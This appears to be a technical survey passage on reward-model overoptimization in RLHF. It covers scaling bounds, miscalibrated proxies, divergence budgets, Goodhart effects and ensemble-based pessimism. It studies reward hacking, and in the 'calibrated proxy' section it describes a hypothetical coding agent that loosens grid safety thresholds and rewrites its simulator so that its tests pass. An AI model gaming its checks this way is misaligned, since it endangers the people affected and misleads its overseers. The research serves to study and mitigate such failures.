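Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derive such a rule from a simplified model. There is a large set of possible responses, and each has a gold reward drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. A new prompt makes each response admissible, meaning a candidate answer, with probability p. The team compares M pairs, which it chooses without knowing the rewards or the prompt. The starting policy picks an admissible response without regard to its reward, so it earns μ on average. The trained policy can use the comparisons but may move at most a divergence K from the starting policy. Its average gain Δ over the starting policy then satisfies

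Δ ≤ σ √(2 min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

With 20,000 comparisons and p = 0.01, log(1 + 2pM) is 6.0. The gain cannot exceed 3.5σ, even with a divergence budget above 6.

The first half of the proof bounds the gain in terms of K. Let R be the reward of the chosen response. Because the starting policy ignores rewards, the average of exp(t(R − μ)) under it is at most exp(t²σ²/2) for any positive t. By a standard inequality, the average of any quantity under the new policy is at most the KL divergence plus the logarithm of the average of that quantity's exponential under the starting policy. Applying this to t(R − μ) gives tΔ ≤ K + t²σ²/2. Dividing by t and setting t = √(2K)/σ, which minimizes the right side, gives Δ ≤ σ√(2K).

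The second half bounds the gain in terms of M. The M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses and give no information about any others, whose expected reward therefore remains μ. Only compared responses can add to the gain, and on average at most 2pM of them are admissible for a given prompt. Even with the exact rewards of these responses, the policy could gain at most Z, the largest R − μ among them, or 0 if none is above average. Then exp(tZ) is at most 1 plus the sum of exp(t(R − μ)) over the admissible compared responses, so its average is at most (1 + 2pM) exp(t²σ²/2). Taking logarithms and dividing by t gives Δ ≤ log(1 + 2pM)/t + tσ²/2. This is the expression from the first half with log(1 + 2pM) in place of K, so the best t gives Δ ≤ σ√(2 log(1 + 2pM)).

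The second half assumes perfect knowledge of every compared response, so the ceiling also applies to noisy labels, and fitting the reward model better cannot raise it. The ceiling grows slowly because extreme values of a normal distribution are rare. The best of 1,000 draws is on average 3.2σ above the mean, and the best of a million is only 4.9σ above it.

Aouad and colleagues also show how to get close to the ceiling. A team with 20,000 comparisons could rank 200 responses by comparing every pair, which takes 19,900 comparisons. The policy then draws a random group of admissible responses from this ranking, as large as K allows, and picks the best. This gain grows with log(p√(2M)) instead of log(1 + 2pM). For a fixed p and a very large M, the two gains differ by a factor of only √2. The gap can be much wider at realistic sizes. For example, with 20,000 comparisons and p = 0.02, the two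 logarithms are 1.4 and 6.7.

### Testing the rule

To test the rule, Aouad and colleagues used a gold reward model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. They collected 600 responses to each of 1,000 prompts, split them into 300 pairs per prompt, and had the gold model label the pairs. They trained the proxies on between 600 and 300,000 of these comparisons. They then applied best-of-N to 128 new prompts with 8,192 responses each, using values of N up to 8,192, where the divergence is about 8.0. For each proxy, they recorded the highest average gold reward achieved at any N.

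For the smallest proxy, a straight line in √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in this peak. A line in log M explained 99.0%, a line in √M 80.3%, and a line in M 57.1%. The √(log M) fit remained good for the larger proxies, and also when noise changed a third of the labels. The results clearly rule out growth in proportion to M or √M. They favor √(log M) over log M much less clearly, because the difference was not statistically significant for the smallest proxy, and log M fitted that proxy slightly better when the labels were noisy.

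Increasing the number of comparisons from 600 to 300,000 raises √(log M) from 2.53 to 3.55, so 500 times as many labels multiply this term by only 1.4. Going from 20,000 labels to 40,000 raises it by about 3% and costs as much as the first 20,000 did. The fitted lines also include a free constant, so the reward may not grow by the same factor.

Aouad and colleagues enlarged the data set by adding prompts, so the number of prompts and training updates increased along with the number of labels. The smallest data set had 600 comparisons covering two prompts, and the largest had 300,000 covering a thousand. Each update used 600 comparisons and each proxy saw its data once, so the smallest data set allowed one update and the largest 500. Some of the improvement may therefore come from more varied prompts or longer training. Gao and colleagues found that repeated passes did not help, which suggests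 that training length is not the main cause, but they used different models and at least 2,000 comparisons.

The model also doesn't explain why the proxies worked on new prompts at all. It assumes that a comparison provides information only about the two responses in it, so taken literally, it predicts no gain on the test responses, which were new. Real reward models generalize from one response to similar ones, and Aouad and colleagues treat p as a rough stand-in for this. The good fit is therefore evidence for the shape of the curve, but much weaker evidence for the mechanism.

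The main experiment did not train a policy either. It used best-of-N, which chooses among responses that the starting model wrote, and exponential tilting, which gives more weight to high-scoring responses in the same pool. Training can lead a policy to produce responses that would almost never appear among 8,192 samples from the starting model, and on which the reward model may be much less accurate. Aouad and colleagues list policy training and human preferences as the next things to test.

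### Why the gold reward falls

The ceiling explains why the gain levels off, but not why it reverses. Within this model, the gain would not reverse if the proxy were the *posterior mean*, which is the expected gold reward of a response given all the comparisons. The policy selects responses using no information about rewards beyond those comparisons, so its expected gold reward equals its expected proxy reward. A larger budget K only adds options, so the best achievable proxy reward cannot fall, and neither can the expected gold reward. A decline therefore means the proxy is miscalibrated.

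For example, suppose true rewards have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. Response A resembles many labeled responses, and its estimated reward is 2 with an error variance of 0.25. Response B resembles none of them, and its estimated reward is 3 with an error variance of 4. If the errors are normal, the posterior mean is the estimate divided by 1 plus the error variance, which is 1.6 for A and 0.6 for B. A policy that follows the raw estimates picks B. A wider search finds more responses like B, so the gold reward can fall while the proxy reward keeps rising.

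*The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* describes the same problem in ordinary decisions, following a 2006 article by Smith and Winkler. People who pick the option with the highest estimate will be disappointed on average, and the remedy is to rank options by their posterior means. If every estimate had the same error variance, this ranking would match the original one, and the policy would only gain less than estimated. Gao and colleagues similarly argued in 2022 that independent, normally distributed noise would slow the growth of the gold reward but never reverse it, so they attributed most of the decline to outputs unlike the reward model's training data.

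Nobody can compute the exact posterior mean for a neural reward model. Developers can approximate it by lowering scores where several reward models disagree, but this works only if the models disagree more where they are wrong.

### When a calibrated proxy is still dangerous

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) reach a much more pessimistic conclusion from a similar model. Their agent knows its environment and can bring about whichever attainable outcome its proxy ranks highest. The proxy is fixed in advance and scores outcomes, not the actions that lead to them. In one example, a coding agent manages software for a power grid and is rewarded for having few outages and passing simulation tests. It could loosen the safety thresholds that trigger protective shutdowns and rewrite the simulator, which would make a large blackout more likely.

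Marklund and colleagues observe that incompetence is often fairly safe. A robot whose policy is an untrained network falls over and lies there. A superintelligent robot that maximizes an untrained network's reward would rearrange the world in pursuit of an arbitrary goal. They call the value of uninformed behavior the *contemporary value*, and the much lower value of competently pursuing an uninformed goal the *primordial value*. Performance is catastrophic if it falls below a safety threshold between the two.

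To stay above the threshold s, the proxy must contain at least this much information about the true reward:

(1/a) × D(s, b)

Here a is the highest probability that any single outcome is attainable, and b is the primordial value plus half the standard deviation of the reward behind it. D(s, b) is the KL divergence between two coins that land heads with probabilities s and b. It grows with the information needed to identify one safe outcome. Most safe outcomes will turn out to be unattainable, so the designer has to identify about 1/a of them.

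Suppose s is 0.5, b is 0.01 and a is one in a million. Then D is 2.3 bits, and the proxy needs at least 2.3 million bits. The hypothetical team's 20,000 comparisons supply at most 20,000 bits. This comparison exaggerates the shortfall, because a language model also learns about human preferences from its pretraining text, and that information counts toward the 2.3 million bits.

The bound holds even if the proxy equals the expected true reward given the information it contains. This is consistent with Aouad and colleagues' result because the two models have different starting points. In Aouad and colleagues' model, the starting policy earns the average reward of all responses, so a policy that follows a posterior mean is not expected to do worse. In Marklund and colleagues' model, ordinary behavior leads to outcomes much better than average. A proxy that scores only outcomes doesn't capture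 this, so it can be right on average about outcomes and still undervalue leaving things as they are. Language models are somewhat like this, since their ordinary replies are far better than random text.

The number of labels a safe proxy needs depends heavily on how well the proxy generalizes. The basic theorem assumes that learning the reward of one outcome provides no information about any other. Marklund and colleagues extend it to groups of outcomes with equal rewards and argue that this hardly helps, because similar outcomes tend to be attainable or unattainable together. If outcomes in a group were attainable independently, a group of a million would contain at least one attainable outcome 63% of the time, and the bound in the example would drop from 2.3 million bits to less than 4. Real cases probably fall in between, so it seems too early to conclude that a safe proxy needs an impossible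 number of labels.

Marklund and colleagues also prove a more encouraging result, which they call Goldilocks' law. However little information the designer can provide, there is some proxy and some positive amount of optimization that improves on the contemporary value. The proof uses a scaled-down copy of the true reward with independent noise added. A little optimization against this proxy helps on average if some default policies are better than others. The result does not cover proxies with systematic errors, and it does not show how to find the right amount of optimization. Designers can also keep updating the reward with new human feedback as the agent acts, a case the theorem on fixed objectives does not cover.

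### Judges inside the training loop

These models treat the proxy as a fixed list of scores. Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) studied judges that compare each policy's new stories during training in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*. They trained a gold judge with 32 billion parameters on 21,000 pairs of Reddit stories, using votes as a sign of human preference. They then used the gold judge's labels on other pairs of human-written stories to train smaller judges of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. Some of these judges gave only a verdict, and others reasoned first. Each smaller judge then trained a policy through an online form of DPO, in which the policy keeps writing new pairs of stories and the judge picks the better one.

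The reasoning judges agreed with the gold judge more often on human-written stories, but the verdict-only judges produced policies with a higher peak gold rating in seven of eight matched comparisons, five of them by a statistically clear margin. Accuracy on a fixed test set was also a poor guide to policy quality when comparing versions of the same judge. A reasoning judge with 79.2% accuracy trained a better policy than a later version with 82.3%.

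One run with a reasoning judge shows overoptimization. Between steps 320 and 460, the policy's Elo rating from its own judge rose from 1,808 to 1,972, while its Elo rating from the gold judge fell from 803 to 501. A 302-point drop means that the gold judge would prefer the earlier policy's story about 85% of the time. Under reasoning judges, larger policies reached their peak gold rating sooner. The 8-billion-parameter policy peaked around step 130, the 4-billion one around step 320, and the two smallest near the end of training. Gao and colleagues found almost no effect of policy size, but they measured divergence instead of training steps, so the results do not necessarily conflict.

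Raychev and colleagues also varied β, the DPO constant that keeps the policy close to its starting model. The gold rating peaked at 357 with β = 0.1 and at 1,122 with β = 0.002, the loosest setting. The usual precaution of keeping the policy close to its starting model would have greatly lowered the quality of these policies. The divergence records were smoothed and incomplete, so the experiment does not establish how far a policy can safely move from its starting model.

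The gold judge was itself a verdict-only model from the same family, so it may be biased toward policies trained with verdict-only judges. A larger model compared 80 pairs of stories from the best policies of each type and chose the verdict-only policy's story 42 times, which is inconclusive. In one of these settings, the verdict-only policy had a high gold rating even though 94% of its stories began with the same line, so a gold model can miss a fault that a person would notice after reading a few stories.

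### Choosing a divergence budget

Aouad and colleagues advise letting the budget K grow like log(pM), because a smaller budget misses possible gains and a larger one risks overoptimization. This advice rests mainly on theory, since they fitted the height of the peak but not the divergence at which it occurs. It also depends on p, which nobody knows for a real reward model. The table gives log(1 + 2pM), the budget beyond which the ceiling stops rising.

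| p | 600 labels | 20,000 labels | 300,000 labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.1 | 10.6 | 13.3 |
| 0.1 | 4.8 | 8.3 | 11.0 |
| 0.01 | 2.6 | 6.0 | 8.7 |
| 0.001 | 0.8 | 3.7 | 6.4 |

With 20,000 labels, a budget of 3.7 corresponds to choosing the best of about 110 responses, and a budget of 10.6 to choosing the best of about 109,000. The formula therefore can't be used to set the budget for a first run. It is more useful for adjusting a budget that already works, since the effect of adding labels depends much less on p. Doubling the labels raises log(pM) by 0.69 and log(p√M) by 0.35. If a team has found that quality peaks at a divergence of 6 with 20,000 labels, it could reasonably try 6.3 to 6.7 with 40,000. To find the first peak, the team still needs people to compare outputs from several stages of training, or another standard it trusts more than the proxy.

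A divergence budget also applies only to the optimization method it was measured on. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning needs a much larger divergence than best-of-N for the same gain, so a divergence limit of 8 from a best-of-N experiment could stop reinforcement learning far too early. For best-of-N, *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) derives conditions under which quality must eventually fall and offers HedgeTune, a procedure for choosing how strongly to optimize.

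No KL budget is safe if the reward model makes rare but enormous errors. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) shows that limiting the KL divergence does not prevent overoptimization when errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme errors are much more common than in a normal distribution. Suppose the starting model gives a worthless output a probability of one in 10 billion, and the reward model overrates it by 1,000 points. Raising that output's probability to 1% increases the average proxy reward by 10 points, but the KL divergence is only 0.17. The χ² divergence, which averages the squares of the probability ratios, would be about a million. *Goodhart in the Planner* (2026) credits Huang and colleagues with showing that limits on χ² give guarantees that limits on KL cannot. It extends their analysis to robot planners and provides a limit that a planner can check using the weights it assigns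 to candidate actions.

Collecting new labels during training can also move the turning point. Gao and colleagues calculate that dividing a run into k rounds, with a reward model retrained on fresh labels for each, would add βd log k to the final gold reward. In the invented example with α = 1 and β = 0.25, reinforcement learning to d = 4 gains 2.6 with one reward model and 4.0 with four rounds. They assume that α and β stay the same in every round, which may not hold if the team has to divide a fixed number of labels among the rounds, since 20,000 labels would give four separate reward models only 5,000 each.

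## Estimating the reward model's uncertainty and penalizing it

A team that cannot collect new labels for every round of training can still try to identify which of the reward model's scores are unreliable. An ordinary reward model outputs only a single number, whether a response resembles thousands of labeled ones or none. Researchers have therefore built reward models that also output an estimate of uncertainty. Training can then use *pessimism*, which means lowering the reward of responses whose scores are uncertain.

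### Missing knowledge and real disagreement

A reward model may give two responses equal scores because it learned from many similar pairs that people are evenly split, or because it had no relevant labels. *Fine-Tuning Language Models via Epistemic Neural Networks* (2022) points out that conventional language models do not distinguish epistemic uncertainty, which more labels would remove, from uncertainty that would remain. A developer who penalizes both kinds also discourages the policy from writing anything on which tastes differ.

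Several reward models trained on the same labels can separate the two. Say that five of them give the first of two jokes a 49, 50, 50, 50 and 51% chance of being preferred, and give the first of two legal arguments a 10, 30, 45, 75 and 90% chance. The average is 50% in both cases. If pᵢ is the prediction of model i and p̄ is the average, the uncertainty about one person's choice splits into two parts:

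p̄(1 − p̄) = average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) + variance of the pᵢ

For the legal arguments, this is 0.25 = 0.165 + 0.085. The 0.165 is the variation among people that the models predict on average. The 0.085 is the disagreement between the models, which estimates epistemic uncertainty. For the jokes, the disagreement is almost zero, so more labels on similar jokes would change little. *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (2026) describes reward models that estimate the two parts separately. Their outputs predict a range of human judgments, and an ensemble measures epistemic uncertainty.

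Labels often don't show how divided people are. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) notes that training usually turns a 51% preference and a 99% preference into the same label, which makes the predicted probabilities less reliable. It recommends keeping the annotators' confidence and training with the Brier score, the squared difference between the predicted probability and the label. The usual logarithmic penalty also works with fractional labels, so keeping the fractions probably matters more than the choice of penalty.

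### Ways to estimate the uncertainty

A toy reward model with two features illustrates the uncertainty that all these methods try to estimate. It scores a response as w₁ × accuracy + w₂ × tables, and training sets the two weights from human labels. If the labeled pairs differ in accuracy but never in their use of tables, the labels determine w₁ but provide no information about w₂. Three such models with different random starting weights might all end with w₁ near 1, while w₂ stays at its starting values of −0.8, 0.3 and 1.1. The three models would then give similar scores to a response without tables, but different scores to one that uses them.

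The most direct method is to train several complete reward models, called an ensemble. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) gave every member the same labels and varied only the scoring layer's random starting weights and the order of the data. *Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) trained each of three members on its own random resample of the labels. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) pretrained a separate language model for each member. Ensembles require more computation for both training and scoring. In the invented run with 10.24 million scores, an ensemble of five would have to compute 51.2 million.

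Sharing most of the network between reward models reduces the computation needed. *Scalable Ensembling for Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (Ahmed, Rafailov and colleagues, 2024) attached three scoring layers to one language model with 1.3 billion parameters and used the lowest of the three scores. Judged by a gold reward model with 6.7 billion parameters, the resulting policy did about as well as one trained with three separate reward models. The shared model also needed one pass through the labels instead of three. However, all three scoring layers receive the same features, so none of them can detect a difference between responses that the shared network does not represent.

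An *epistemic neural network* replaces the separate members with an extra random input, z. Each value of z gives a different reward function, so running the network with many values produces a spread of scores. The danger is that training makes all these functions alike, even where the labels give no reason to. *Efficient Exploration for LLMs* (2024) counters this by minimizing

λ × (distance of the weights from their random start) + (prediction loss, averaged over z)

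In the toy model, changing w₂ cannot improve the predictions, so the distance term keeps it at its random value. To save computation, developers often put the random input into a small added network called an epinet. Many epinets include a *prior network*, a randomly chosen function that training never changes. Training can cancel its effect on responses with relevant labels, but the random differences remain elsewhere. In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) used an epistemic network as the reward model for Google's Gemma language models, mainly to decide which comparisons to request.

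The *Laplace approximation* needs only one trained reward model. It treats the training loss near the final weights θ* as a bowl:

loss(θ) ≈ loss(θ*) + ½ (θ − θ*)ᵀ H (θ − θ*)

H is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, which measures how steeply the loss rises in each direction. The labels rule out other values of the weights in steep directions, but many values fit equally well in directions that are almost flat. The approximation is a normal distribution over the weights with mean θ* and covariance H⁻¹. Suppose there are 100 labeled pairs, the two responses in each pair differ only in accuracy, by one unit, and the predictions are near 50%. Each pair adds about 0.25 to the curvature for w₁. If the regularization adds another 1, the total is 26 and the standard deviation of w₁ is 1/√26, or about 0.2. The curvature for w₂ is only the 1 from the regularization, so its standard deviation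 is 1.

H has one row and one column per weight, so for a model with 1.3 billion weights it would have more than 10^18 entries. Cercola, Capretti and Formentin (2025), in *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference*, therefore apply the approximation only to the scoring layer, which has about 512 weights in their small language model. *Bayesian Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2024) applies it to small trainable matrices added throughout the network, and reports that this reduces overoptimization in best-of-N sampling compared with using a single estimate or an ensemble. Both versions ignore uncertainty in the rest of the network's weights.

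The probabilities a judge assigns to its possible ratings provide another estimate of its uncertainty. In *Judging the Judges*, Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026) have each judge rate a response from 1 to 5 and use the probability of each digit to compute an expected rating and a variance. They then average the judges' expected ratings, weighting each by 1/(1 + variance). If one judge gives a 4 with 90% probability and a 5 with 10%, its expected rating is 4.1 and its weight is 0.92. If another gives a 1 or a 5 with 50% probability each, its expected rating is 3 and its weight is 0.2. The weighted average is 3.9, compared with an unweighted average of 3.55.

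This spread does not separate epistemic uncertainty from expected disagreement among people, and a judge can be confidently wrong. In one of Liu and colleagues' examples, the rubric required a response to state that nobody should override a child's refusal to donate bone marrow. The response argued the opposite. GPT-4o mini gave it an expected rating of 4.99, so it must have put at least 99% of the probability on a 5. A second judge's expected rating was 1.96.

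### Scores with no common zero

Comparisons determine only the differences between scores, so each member of an ensemble can add its own constant to all its scores for a prompt. The variance of the raw scores then mixes real disagreement with these arbitrary constants. Suppose one member gives responses A and B the scores 2 and 3. A second member would give them 3 and 2, but it adds 10 to every score, which makes 13 and 12. Apart from that constant, the two members differ by one point on each response. The average score is 7.5 for both responses, but the variance is 30.25 for A and 20.25 for B. A penalty of half the variance would put A five points below B solely because of the added constant.

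Subtracting the average of each group of responses, as GRPO does, would not remove this difference. Taking the lowest score would not help either, because the first member's scores are always lower, so the second member's would never be used.

Eisenstein and colleagues fix the reward's zero point during training by adding a small penalty on the square of r(A) + r(B) for each labeled pair. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) subtracts each member's average score on other responses to the same prompt before taking the minimum. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, subtract a fixed reference response from every response, so the uncertainty is also that of a difference between responses. They suggest the most common kind of response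 in the data as the reference. Judges that use a fixed scale have a related problem, because one judge may be more lenient than another.

### Rules for lowering the reward

Once the members share a zero, there are several ways to combine their scores r₁, …, r_k into one pessimistic reward:

- the minimum: the lowest of r₁, …, r_k
- the variance penalty: mean − λ × variance
- the lower confidence bound: mean − c × standard deviation

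Suppose five members score response A at 1.8, 1.9, 2.0, 2.1 and 2.2, and score response B at 0.5, 1.0, 3.0, 3.5 and 4.5.

| | Mean | Minimum | Mean − 0.5 × variance | Mean − standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.00 | 1.80 | 1.99 | 1.86 |
| B | 2.50 | 0.50 | 1.35 | 0.98 |

A policy trained on the mean would favor B, and one trained on any of the pessimistic rewards would favor A. With the variance penalty, the ranking changes when λ passes 0.22. A good λ for one ensemble may be wrong for another that scores on a different scale, because doubling every score doubles the mean but quadruples the variance.

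Hahami and colleagues show that the mean, the minimum and the variance penalty all follow from one formula. They imagine an adversary who may replace the estimated distribution of a response's reward with a worse one, at a cost of β times the KL divergence between the two. The worst average reward, including this cost, is

−β log(average of exp(−r/β))

When β is very large, the penalty for changing the distribution is too large for the adversary to change it, so the result is the mean. When β is close to zero, the adversary can put all the weight on the lowest score, so the result is the minimum. If the rewards follow a normal distribution, the result is exactly the mean minus variance/(2β), which is the variance penalty with λ = 1/(2β).

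Hahami and colleagues propose setting β to the coefficient of the divergence penalty in policy training, which would leave one less number to tune. If that coefficient is small, the variance penalty can become far too large. Coste and colleagues used a divergence coefficient of 0.01 in some of their training runs, which would make λ equal to 50. Response B would then get a reward of −112.5, although no member scores it below 0.5. The exact formula gives 0.52. The best λ in Coste and colleagues' best-of-N experiments was only 0.5. Hahami and colleagues acknowledge that the two coefficients need not be equal and that the variance formula can fall below every member's score.

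The variance is also hard to estimate from a few ensemble members. Hahami and colleagues calculate that the typical error is about 71% with five members, and by the same formula, reducing the error to 10% would take 201 members. A policy that searches through many responses will tend to find some that the members happen to score similarly, so the penalty is most likely to be too small for the responses it chooses.

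### What pessimism can guarantee

Zhu and colleagues proved that pessimism can succeed where training on the plain estimate fails. They assume that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features and that people's choices follow the Bradley-Terry formula. From n comparisons they estimate the weights θ̂, along with a region that contains the true weights with high probability. The policy is then trained on the lowest value it could have under any weights in that region:

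(φ − v)·θ̂ − f × √((φ − v)ᵀ (Σ + κI)⁻¹ (φ − v))

Here φ is the average feature vector of the policy's responses and v is the reference. Σ summarizes how the labeled pairs differ, f sets the size of the region, and κ is a small constant that keeps the inverse finite. The penalty is large for features on which few labeled pairs differ. If 200 of 20,000 pairs differ by one unit in a feature, the uncertainty about its weight is a tenth of what it would be if only two did.

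If the true weights are in the region, every policy's true value is at least its pessimistic value. The chosen policy has the highest pessimistic value, so its true value is at least the best policy's pessimistic value. That pessimistic value is below the best policy's true value by at most twice the best policy's penalty. The chosen policy's true value is therefore guaranteed to be within twice that penalty of the best policy's, however badly the reward model overrates other responses.

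This is the coverage condition, which requires the labels to cover what the best policy does, but not everything a policy could do. The same argument holds for any other policy, so pessimistic training does almost as well as any policy that the labels cover well.

Zhu and colleagues also give a case with four possible responses in which maximizing the plain estimate loses at least 0.1 in expected reward, however many comparisons there are. With pessimism, the loss shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. Suppose a poor response appears in one comparison on average, whatever the size of the data set. In about 37% of data sets, it appears exactly once. If it wins that comparison by luck, the plain estimate rates it as highly as the model allows, and a policy that maximizes the estimate will choose it. The pessimistic rule subtracts a large penalty because the score rests on one comparison.

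The guarantee does not depend on the number of model-made scores, so a falling label fraction does not weaken it as long as the number and coverage of human labels stay the same. It also applies to a fully optimized policy, with no limit on how far the policy diverges from its starting model. This would solve much of the problem if the guarantee's assumptions held for language models, but a neural reward model learns its own features, and nobody can compute a region that reliably contains the true reward function. Zhu and colleagues suggest approximations, including keeping the policy close to its starting model.

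Even the idealized version gives only a weak guarantee at realistic sizes. The possible loss is f times a factor for coverage. With 512 features, 20,000 comparisons and rewards between −3 and 3, f is about 3.5 before multiplying by an unspecified constant, and the whole range of rewards is only 6.

### Evidence from ensembles of reward models

The 2023 experiments that established reward model ensembles for language models used models that are very small by current standards. Coste and colleagues labeled pairs of responses with a 7-billion-parameter gold reward model, and in some experiments flipped 25% of the labels to imitate human disagreement. They then trained ensembles of five proxy reward models, each with 7 million to 1.3 billion parameters. With best-of-N sampling, ensembles of 44-million-parameter proxies reached a final gold reward up to about 30% higher than a single reward model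 did, and up to about 75% higher when the labels were noisy. There was no overoptimization with the ensemble's minimum or the variance penalty, even at N = 12,500, but there was with the plain mean when the labels were noisy.

In reinforcement learning, the pessimistic rules reduced overoptimization but did not eliminate it. Adding a small divergence penalty (coefficient 0.01) eliminated it without noticeably reducing performance. With a single reward model, this required a coefficient of 0.2, which substantially reduced the policy's performance. The results are good evidence that ensembles help with random errors. But like other experiments with randomly flipped labels, they provide little evidence about consistent errors.

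Eisenstein and colleagues trained on human labels instead. They pretrained five copies of Google's T5 language model at each of three sizes, with different random seeds, and fine-tuned each copy five times, which gave 25 reward models per task and size. Their accuracy on held-out comparisons was nearly identical, with a standard deviation below one percentage point. However, when two reward models with different pretraining scored the same 16 responses, their top-scoring responses differed more than half the time. Reward models with nearly the same accuracy on the original data would therefore train a policy to do very different things.

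Eisenstein and colleagues then compared ensembles of five reward models. On summarization with best-of-N sampling, summaries chosen by a single reward model beat the starting policy's 85.3% of the time on average. An ensemble whose members differed only in their fine-tuning seeds reached 87.3%, and one whose members differed in their pretraining seeds reached 90%. Averaging the members' scores was usually the best way to combine them, or close to it, and taking the minimum did worse. This conflicts with Coste and colleagues' results, perhaps because Eisenstein and colleagues never chose among more than 64 responses in these tests, so there were fewer chances to find an extreme error.

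The evaluator that produced these win rates was a larger T5 model trained on the same human labels. When Eisenstein and colleagues used a different language model as the evaluator, ensembles still did better than single reward models, but reinforcement learning showed more overoptimization. The original evaluator apparently made some of the same mistakes as the reward models.

More recent work has looked at whether accounting for uncertainty makes training more dependable, even if it doesn't raise average quality. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan, 2025) uses the ensemble's mean as the reward and its variance to set how strongly to limit changes in each response's probability. The policy can therefore move less toward a response whose score is more uncertain.

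Using an ensemble of ten reward models, the researchers trained GPT-2, a small language model, 80 times with this method and 80 times in the ordinary way. They used a larger reward model as the gold standard for scoring the resulting policies. The share that did worse than the starting model was 29% with ordinary training and 5% with this method, and the average gold reward did not differ significantly. A team that can do only one training run may care more about reducing the risk of a bad policy than about a slightly better average.

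The method assumes that the errors are independent, normally distributed and zero on average. Six further comparisons, using language models as judges, also showed lower risk. In these, the judge gave a range of plausible scores, training used random scores from that range, and the midpoint counted as the true score, so the estimated variance was correct by construction and the lower risk is unsurprising. Only the GPT-2 experiment tested whether disagreement between reward models helps estimate their errors.

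Fu and Xue (2026), in *UMM-RM*, retested the 2023 rules with four-member ensembles of a 1.1-billion-parameter model. They compared the ensembles with a single reward model made by training several specialized parts and averaging their weights. The merged model generally led to a higher gold reward than the ensembles and required running only one model, but the gold reward still declined after its peak. The baseline, an ordinary reward model, agreed with people on only 44.6% of helpfulness comparisons, which is worse than guessing. The ensembles reached only about 55%, so it is too early to conclude that merging is better for competent reward models.

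Caution at one stage of training may also backfire later. *Pessimism's Paradox* reports that models trained more conservatively on fixed data later exploited a learned reward more when they trained on their own new responses. The conservative training kept the policy close to its starting model rather than penalizing uncertain scores, so the result is not direct evidence against the rules above. But it suggests that a policy's safety during offline training is a poor guide to its behavior under further optimization.

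### Dropping cases on which judges disagree

Liu and colleagues applied the idea to rubrics. They trained a 4-billion-parameter policy with GRPO, using eight responses per prompt and either one judge or two. When two judges' ratings of a response differ by more than 30% of the scale (1.2 points on a scale of 1 to 5), their rule replaces the response's reward with the average reward of the undisputed responses in its group, so GRPO gives the response no weight in the update. The table shows scores on 3,931 English conversations from HealthBench, a test of medical advice graded with rubrics.

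| Source of the reward | Score |
|---|---|
| No training | 0.257 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0.296 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 0.338 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.339 |
| Gemini and DeepSeek, plain average | 0.307 |
| Gemini and DeepSeek, disputed responses dropped | 0.347 |
| DeepSeek and GPT-4o mini, weighted by confidence | 0.330 |
| DeepSeek and GPT-4o mini, weighted, disputed responses dropped | 0.364 |

Averaging two judges was worse than using the better one alone, and dropping disputed responses accounted for most of the improvement. GPT-4o mini also graded the test, so Liu and colleagues regraded the responses with a judge from another developer. The best combination's lead over the best single judge fell only from 2.5 points to 2.3. The combination also outscored a policy trained with the larger GPT-4o as its only judge, for about a quarter of the judge fees.

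The size of the benefit is less certain than the table suggests. On a smaller test with Gemini and DeepSeek, the score was 0.314 with nothing dropped, 0.273 with 2% of responses dropped, 0.330 with 5% and 0.301 with 9%. There is no obvious reason why dropping 2% would hurt so much when dropping 5% helps, so training runs may vary this much by chance. The confidence intervals would not show that variation because they cover only the choice of test prompts. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions with known answers, Liu and colleagues averaged five training runs. The best combination scored 0.412 and the best single judge 0.406, which is not a significant difference.

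Much of the disagreement also came from one judge being more lenient than the other. In four later runs that paired GPT-4o mini with a newer DeepSeek model, the rule dropped about a quarter of the responses, and GPT-4o mini had rated 99.6% of those higher than the DeepSeek model had. If one judge's ratings are a point higher on average, the rule drops a response when that gap widens by 0.2 points, but the gap must shift by 2.2 points in the other direction before the rule drops one. Adjusting the judges' ratings to a common average first would make the rule measure disagreement about particular responses.

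Dropping is milder than pessimism, because a disputed response gets a neutral reward instead of a low one. In the bone marrow example, taking the minimum would have counted the stricter judge's objection, whereas dropping ignores the response. Liu and colleagues warn that their rule can discard cases where one judge detects a safety problem that the other misses.

### Errors that all members share

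The main objection to all these methods is *shared error*, a mistake that every member of an ensemble makes. If the more accurate answers in the toy reward model's labeled pairs usually also contain tables, every member may learn to reward tables. Five members might then give an inaccurate answer full of tables scores of 2.9, 3.0, 3.0, 3.0 and 3.1. The variance is 0.004, so the variance penalty is negligible, and the minimum is still 2.9. No rule based only on these five scores can distinguish this answer from a good one.

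Suppose each member's error has variance s², and the errors of any two members have correlation ρ. For k members,

error variance of the mean = s² × (ρ + (1 − ρ)/k)

expected variance between members = s² × (1 − ρ)

If five ensemble members each have an error variance of s² and their errors are independent, their mean has an error variance of 0.2s² and the variance across members is s². If the errors have a correlation of 0.9, the mean's error variance rises to 0.92s² while the variance across members falls to 0.1s². Correlated errors therefore make the members agree more while making averaging less useful. Even with 50 members, the mean's error variance would only fall to 0.90s².

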